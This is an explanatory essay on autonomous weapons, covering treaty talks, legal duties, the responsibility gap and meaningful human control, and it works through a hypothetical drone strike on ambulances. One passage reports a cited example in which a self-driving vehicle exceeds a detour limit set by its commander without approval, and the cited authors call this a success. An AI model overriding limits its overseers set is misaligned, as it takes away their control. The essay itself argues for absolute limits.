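Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, the treaty's group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules. The group left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to Anews, a Turkish news site. Drafts from its earlier sessions listed limits on target type, duration, area and scale among the ways to keep weapons under human control, so even governments that disagree about a treaty have found these limits worth discussing.

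In November the convention's review conference considered this text. After five days of talks, governments gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the experts' mandate, and the conference replaced it with "develop".

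The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Anews reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a resolution that 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee in October. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, called the mandate "watered-down" and said that more than 95 countries had spoken in favour of a treaty at the conference.

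The decision is modest progress because the experts now have a text to work on and a deadline for their recommendations. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty that almost every other member wants. The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited by Yeni Şafak.

### Whether a treaty would help

Neither government claims that autonomous weapons are outside the law. Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law already covers these weapons, since it requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Russia has told the expert group for years that existing law is enough.

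Supporters reply that these duties are too general to tell a commander whether she may launch. The legal test is whether the expected harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Two lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether an average of 0.16 wrong attacks is excessive for a missile launcher. A treaty that limited autonomous weapons to areas without civilians would settle the question, but it would also forbid some attacks that do more good than harm, such as a small search for a launcher about to fire at a city.

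The United States also argued, in a 2018 paper for the expert group, that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. Munitions could switch themselves off when they miss their target, and uncrewed machines could wait longer before firing because they have no crew to protect. Russia has similarly argued that automation can avoid human errors. For example, if a tired pilot misidentified 5 per cent of civilian vehicles and software misidentified only 2 per cent, a ban could lead to more deaths.

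This is a serious point, but a lower error rate can still mean more wrong attacks if the number of searches grows enough, as with targeting software. The American argument therefore works best together with limits on area and scale, which treaty supporters are asking for. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether each government should set those limits for itself.

An armed force that sets its own limits can change them quickly when it learns something, but it can also drop them quickly when it is losing. Treaty supporters want to make limits harder to drop, and they also worry about users other than armed forces. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that armed groups and criminals could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people. A treaty might keep factories from making such weapons in large numbers, though it would not bind criminal gangs.

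Checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but a change of settings can allow a drone that needed a person's approval to attack by itself. Governments might agree to record each activation and show the records to investigators after a disputed attack, though few armies would willingly share them with an enemy. Limits on the type of weapon would be easier to check than limits on how people use it. For example, a government would struggle to explain a small drone with explosives and software for recognising human bodies as a defence against missiles.

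If consensus fails, supporters could negotiate elsewhere, for instance through the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch points to the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, which other countries adopted despite the objections of some major military powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, but most of the world's governments gave up landmines.

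In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave the landmine ban because they feared an attack. Countries in that position would also have the strongest reasons to want autonomous weapons, and joining a treaty without Russia would mean giving up weapons that their most likely enemy keeps.

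## Who answers for the harm

Even careful limits will not prevent every wrong attack, and when one happens, the victims' families will want to know who is to blame. People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. For example, we excuse a driver whose brakes fail without warning, but not one who ignored a warning light for a week.

Speed mainly makes harm harder to prevent. A ship's crew with eleven seconds to deal with an apparent missile may know that their equipment sometimes mistakes jets for missiles, but they have no time to check. Large numbers and opaque software mainly make harm harder to foresee. Software is opaque if even its makers can't explain why it gives a particular answer, which is common when it has learned from examples instead of following written rules. An officer with 200 slow drones may have minutes to call any one of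 them back but not know which is about to go wrong.

Using many autonomous systems at once makes some harm easier to foresee. An officer who releases 200 drones with independent errors can be nearly certain that at least one will attack the wrong target, without knowing which. Much of the dispute about responsibility is over whether foreseeing harm in this general way is enough to hold the officer responsible.

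### Six ambulances

In a hypothetical case, a commander releases 200 drones for an hour over a district where enemy rocket launchers are moving towards a town. The army has approved the software, and she has drawn the boundary carefully. But all the drones share a fault that makes them classify vans with loaded roof racks as rocket launchers. Twenty minutes later, six ambulances with stretchers on their roofs drive into the district. Drones hit all six within 40 seconds, killing 14 people, and the commander's screen shows six launchers destroyed.

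She would have needed about 30 seconds to open the first picture and notice a red cross, then ten more to order all the drones to stop, and by then the last ambulance was already burning. If the ambulances had been a minute apart, the same order would have saved five of them. Whether she could have prevented most of the deaths therefore depends on how far apart the ambulances were.

### The duties to verify and to cancel

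Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, is the main legal rule on care in attack. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as ambulances do. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts similar duties.

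It is unclear what the duty to verify required of the commander. If releasing the drones was a single attack, she arguably met the duty by checking the district and the type of target beforehand. If each of the six strikes was a separate attack, nobody verified the target of any of them. The treaty's drafters had no reason to settle this, because in 1977 the person who started an attack usually knew roughly how many targets it had.

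Because the duty covers only what is "feasible", it also requires less when there is less time. That is fair to a crew under missile attack, but it would be less fair to excuse a commander who had all morning to choose a weapon and chose one that left her no time later. The duty to choose suitable weapons and methods covers that earlier decision, so lack of time during the attack is not a complete excuse.

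The duty to cancel an attack has a similar weakness, because it depends on what becomes apparent to the commander. The commander's screen showed launchers, so the commander saw no reason to cancel. If the law required nothing more, an army could make the duty easier to meet by giving its officers less information. A more sensible reading is that doing everything feasible includes arranging to receive pictures of what the drones hit.

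Breaking Article 57 is not automatically a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, prosecutors generally have to prove intent and knowledge, and the commander intended to hit rocket launchers. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as enough to convict for some unlawful attacks. A commander who had read about the fault and launched anyway would therefore be much more likely to be convicted than one who had never heard of it.

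### Why command responsibility fits machines badly

Courts can also punish commanders for crimes their subordinates commit. Under Additional Protocol I, a superior is responsible if she did not take all feasible measures to stop a breach that she knew was coming, or that her information should have enabled her to foresee. The Rome Statute is stricter with military commanders because it requires only that they "should have known". A commander who never asked for reports might therefore escape responsibility under the Protocol but not under the Statute. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Rome Statute.

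Both rules depend on a subordinate's crime, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no intentions. They also assume that the commander can influence her subordinates in ways that work on people, such as training them, threatening them with punishment, and arresting looters before they do something worse. Soldiers who are about to commit a massacre often show some sign of it, whereas drones with a shared fault may attack the right targets for weeks and then hit six ambulances in a minute.

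The doctrine still covers crimes by the people who work with the drones, for instance if an operator deliberately sends drones to attack a hospital and his superior ignores it. The commander can also be held responsible for her own decision to launch. That charge doesn't require a subordinate, but prosecutors have to prove her own intent or recklessness, and in the case of the ambulances they probably couldn't.

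Militaries also hold commanders responsible in a broader sense, without criminal courts. Filler points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that a US Navy captain who is asleep during a negligent collision still loses her command, because she failed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. The investigators who blamed the captain of the Gettysburg reasoned similarly. An advantage of applying this rule to drones is that nobody has to prove a crime. But unlike the captain, who trained and supervised the sailors on watch, the drone commander received finished software from people she may never have met.

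Article 91 of the same protocol also makes a state responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. The families would not have to show which officer was at fault, but they would usually need their own government to take up the claim, because foreign states are mostly immune from lawsuits. There would also have to be a violation, and an honest mistake made after proper precautions may not be one.

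### The argument of Matthias and Sparrow

Some philosophers think that autonomous weapons create responsibility gaps, a term Andreas Matthias used in 2004 in a general argument about machines that learn. He argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour in use, so at some point neither its maker nor its user can predict or control it well enough to be held responsible. The machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is responsible.

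Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. It has five steps:

1. A country fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't answer for an autonomous weapon's choices, because they built it to make choices they could not foresee.
3. The commander can't, because her orders don't determine what it attacks.
4. The weapon can't, because blaming or punishing a machine makes no sense.
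5. So nobody can, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the first step by appealing to respect. He argues that if nobody has to answer for killing an enemy, we treat that enemy like vermin, and that the dead person's relatives deserve to know who was responsible and for what reasons. He accepts that any war includes some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He makes the same complaint about anti-personnel mines.

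The steps about programmers and commanders are easier to attack. Sparrow's example is a weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. He says that weapons which only steer themselves after launch raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The 200 drones are somewhere in between. They choose targets, but they hit the ambulances because of a fault in recognising vehicles, not for reasons of their own. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another, and this seems to be an example.

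Matthias's argument fits the drones better. If their software learned from thousands of pictures, nobody could have found the fault by reading the code. But these drones do not learn in flight, so the army could have tested the exact version it used. Weekly retraining would make the drones more like the machines Matthias had in mind.

### Does the commander accept the risk?

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman replies to Sparrow that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame when autonomous weapons kill wrongfully. In a common version of this reply, the commander is to blame for releasing the drones despite knowing they might hit the wrong vehicle.

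Champagne and Tonkens (2015) go further in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggesting that a person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of high office. In the case of the ambulances, the families would then have a specific person to hold responsible. The agreement might also make the commander more careful, because she would know that her career depended on software she had not written.

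But even if she had agreed, she would not have known about the roof racks. It seems fair to demand her resignation on these terms, much as government ministers sometimes resign over mistakes by their staff. Sending her to prison for a fault she couldn't have discovered would be unfair, even if she had signed a form accepting it. Her agreement also has to be voluntary, which is doubtful if she would lose her post for refusing.

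A better argument comes from civil law, which deals with compensation rather than punishment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) explains that courts ask whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. It concludes that people who deploy an AI agent can't use its unpredictability as an excuse, because that is part of the risk they could foresee. The commander knew that drones can confuse vehicles and that civilians use roads, so by this standard she had to take reasonable precautions against that kind of mistake, even if she didn't know about roof racks.

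The commander's blame then depends on what she did before the launch, when she could still act. She could have ordered all the drones to wait two minutes after the first strike while someone checked the situation. In the invented case, that order would have saved five ambulances. If the delay would have done little harm, she deserves some blame for not ordering it. If the enemy would have used those two minutes to fire rockets at the town, she may have been right to accept the risk of attacking without a pause.

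Civil law is only a partial guide, however. It doesn't let a factory owner kill a few neighbours because the factory's products are valuable, but the law of war allows an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians if their deaths are not excessive compared with the military gain. A commander who could foresee such deaths therefore did not necessarily do wrong.

### Sharing the responsibility

The commander was only one of the people whose decisions led to the deaths. Hepworth and colleagues argue that every autonomous weapon has a chain of human decisions behind it, and therefore a chain of responsibility.

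In the case of the ambulances, suppose the engineers trained the software on only a few pictures of vans with roof racks. The testers tested it on 300 civilian vehicles, none of which carried stretchers. An official approved an update without asking for new tests, and the commander did not ask whether medical convoys used the road. If each of them was a little careless, each deserves part of the blame, even though none of these mistakes alone would have killed anyone.

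It is also possible that all four did a reasonable job. The engineers may have used the best pictures available, and 300 vehicles may have been a generous test. In that case, none of the four is to blame. Hepworth and colleagues are right that people made the decisions, but that doesn't show that any of the decisions were bad.

Filler argues that such gaps come from institutions' choices rather than from the technology. He distinguishes tracing how a system reached a result from having a person who must answer for it. A log might record that roof racks raised the software's confidence from 40 to 95 per cent, but not whose job it was to test for that. An army can decide this in advance by naming one officer to answer for the tests and another to answer for each update, which would at least prevent everyone from claiming afterwards that it was somebody else's job.

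Filler also argues that nobody can ethically or legally use a system unless they can reliably understand how it will behave where they plan to use it. On this view, the official who approved an untested update is culpable even if he knew of no fault, because he should have realised he didn't know enough. This seems right for an update that changes how drones recognise vehicles. But the standard would rule out almost any weapon if it applied to every possible mistake, since no test covers everything.

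### Payment without fault

A country could still have to pay for harm even if nobody was careless. Under strict liability, someone who does a dangerous thing has to pay for the harm it causes even if she was careful, as companies that use explosives often do. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains that this is easier to justify than punishment because it requires only a fairly simple causal connection, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons under a new category of "war torts".

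This works well in the ambulance case. The drones that killed 14 people belonged to a known army, so the families would get money without having to prove what a programmer knew. The army would also have a financial reason to find the fault before the drones killed anyone else.

That reason may be weak. At an invented rate of $200,000 per death, the army would pay $2.8 million, less than the price of one Patriot interceptor. Money also doesn't give the families the explanation Sparrow thinks they deserve. An army that hides which drones were its own, or a government that has lost the war, may never pay.

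Blycha and colleagues consider it an open question whether the law should impose strict liability on whoever deploys an AI agent, including whoever is responsible for an agent that directs a swarm. They worry that people would avoid agents altogether if they couldn't manage the cost of liability, for instance through insurance, and they are promoting their own technical and legal system for managing it. In the case of weapons, a cost that made some armies hesitate would do no harm.

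The table compares four versions of the case.

| What people knew about the fault | Who is to blame | Should the state pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers found it and told the commander, who launched anyway | The commander, perhaps criminally | Yes |
| Testers found it and left it out of their report | The testers | Yes |
| Nobody found it, but ordinary tests would have | Whoever approved the software without those tests | Yes |
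| No reasonable test would have found it | Probably nobody | Yes, under strict liability |

Only the last row describes a real responsibility gap. Sparrow's conclusion holds only if this row is typical of autonomous weapons. With current drones, the third row is probably more common, because armies change their software often and can't test every version thoroughly. Someone is to blame in those cases, although secrecy may keep the families from finding out who.

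### Meaningful human control

If a real gap is possible, it would be better to build weapons that avoid it. People usually demand meaningful human control, but they disagree about what it involves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the best-known philosophical account. They agree that a person in the loop is not enough, and instead propose two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. One test is to ask what the system would do if the facts were different. One example is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The drones have the same problem. They may hit real launchers all morning, but they are responding to loads on vehicle roofs,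 while the commander's reason for attacking a vehicle is that it can fire rockets.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. She doesn't have to be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver who can't steer is still responsible for the crash because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Similarly, an officer who failed to check a weapon before releasing it may be responsible for what it does once she can no longer stop it.

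This account deals well with speed. The crew of a tank with Trophy can't intervene once a rocket is in the air, but they may still have meaningful control if Trophy reliably distinguishes rockets from other objects and they understand when to switch it off. An analyst who approves a target every 20 seconds may not have meaningful control, even though no attack happens without her approval.

Two hundred drones running the same program are no harder to understand than one if they work separately. If they exchange information and divide up targets, someone may understand each drone but not the group. In their account of meaningful human control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers may need to set a reasonable threshold for reliability, but they don't give one. They also accept that people can disagree about which reasons matter, and that a system under meaningful human control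 can serve a bad purpose.

Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that people can have meaningful control over weapons that rely on AI. Lists of requirements for such control usually include an informed and trained operator, a predictable system and enough time to step in. Schwarz argues that the technology itself limits what operators can perceive, know and do in time, and shapes how they think about the decision. This is a serious problem for the tracing condition if even engineers can't explain the software. It is less serious for simpler weapons such as Aegis, because the officer who writes the rules can understand them, even if she can't predict every situation in which they will apply.

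### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues report that the expert group in Geneva has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". They would go further and replace control with meaningful human command, which extends mission command to machines. They say control depends on whether an individual can understand and override a machine, while command relies on the whole unit's procedures to keep people accountable.

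In their main example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a self-driving vehicle. She tells it to stay hidden and to report back if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this but cannot get a message through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision when she hears about it later. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, since a good human subordinate would probably have done the same.

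Letting a machine exceed its limits because it judges that a person would approve is reasonable when it is trying to save someone's life. It would be much more worrying in an armed drone. The commander of the 200 drones can't make the attack on the ambulances acceptable by approving it afterwards. Weapons should therefore have absolute limits on area, time and targets, even if a launcher sometimes escapes as a result.

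In the ambulance case, under meaningful human command, the commander clearly had the duty to prevent harm, and her unit shared it. The idea is less useful for deciding who deserves blame, because she can set a clear purpose and sensible limits and still have software with a fault that nobody mentioned to her. The tracking condition would at least show what was wrong with the drones. The two ideas could be combined, using the tracking condition to decide which machines are fit for use and command procedures to decide who may use them.

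### The operator who takes the blame

Even if responsibility is shared in theory, an investigation may blame a nearby operator who had little control over the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, automation left people to deal with confusing situations at short notice.

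In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. American accident investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's weak safety practices. Vasquez did something wrong, but Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, and had done too little to make sure she kept watching.

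In the case of the ambulances, the obvious person to blame is a young sergeant who sat at the console with a working stop button. The incident report might say, truthfully, that he "failed to intervene". Filler warns of a "moral car wash", in which blame can shift to subordinates like him while senior leaders claim that they lacked knowledge or control.

Investigators could guard against it by showing a recording of the same screen to ten other trained sergeants who don't know what happened. If nine of them also miss the ambulances, the sergeant did about as well as anyone could, and the investigators should look at the people who designed the screen and decided how many drones he had to watch. If nine of them stop the attack, it is fairer to blame him. The army could run the same test before it uses the drones, which would be more useful because it could prevent such an attack.

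Operators aren't always blamed. As far as is publicly known, the army punished no member of the Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Sparing operators is often fair, but if the investigation stops there, nobody answers for the design or the training. The officer in Champagne and Tonkens's proposal would consent to being a sort of moral crumple zone. That is better than being made one without warning, but it could still protect the people who supplied bad software from blame.

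### Whether answering afterwards is enough

Even if the army solved all these problems, so that the right people always answered for a wrong attack, some critics would still object to the weapons. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons belong to a long history of systematic killing, in which organisations sort people into categories and kill them by routine. One of their examples is the American war in Vietnam, where commanders measured success by counting bodies. This gave soldiers a reason to count people as enemies, and anyone in loose black clothes could look like one.

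Renic and Schwarz think this kind of killing degrades both the targets and the people who kill them. The targets become items in a category, with no chance to show that they don't belong there. The people who do the killing get used to following a procedure and stop making moral decisions. Barack Obama described something similar in the American drone programme, saying that its machinery had become "too easy" and that he had to remind everyone that it wasn't target practice. Renic and Schwarz discuss Nazi Germany as an extreme case, but they explicitly do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

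This objection would apply even if the 200 drones had hit six real launchers and killed only enemy soldiers, because no person would have looked at those soldiers and decided to kill them. Compensating the families or punishing the commander would not change that.

The usual reply is that human soldiers also kill wrongly. They shoot prisoners out of anger, fire at cars out of fear, and make honest mistakes. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite research by Larry Lewis which found that misidentification led to close to half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan. Machines do not take revenge, and better software might prevent some of these casualties.

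Renic and Schwarz agree that people often fail to show good judgement, but argue that machines can't show it at all. A soldier may notice something the rules don't cover, such as a fighter who is trying to surrender, and decide not to shoot. They also argue that machines would replace the crimes people commit in anger with colder crimes by a whole organisation, which may be harder to notice and stop.

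The strength of the objection that autonomous weapons raise a problem of respect depends on what they replace. An infantryman who can see a face has a real chance to hold his fire, but an artillery crew firing at a map reference twenty kilometres away does not, and most people accept artillery. *Robots and Respect* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) argues that there is no real difference in respect between autonomous weapons and the ones armies already use. It responds to Sparrow's paper of the same name, which allowed that some tightly limited uses might pass other ethical tests but argued that the weapons still raise a problem of respect. The objection hardly applies when the targets are missiles, which have nobody aboard.

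The argument that a soldier might show mercy is strongest when drones hunt for people, but even there the number of deaths matters too. Suppose that human crews would mistakenly hit 30 ambulances in a war and drones would hit ten. The people in the other 20 ambulances would have a strong claim to the safer weapon, and it would be hard to justify their deaths on the grounds that a soldier might have shown mercy. But no army has publicly shown that its drones would make fewer such mistakes than its soldiers, and a fair comparison would have to include the rare day on which every drone makes the same mistake.
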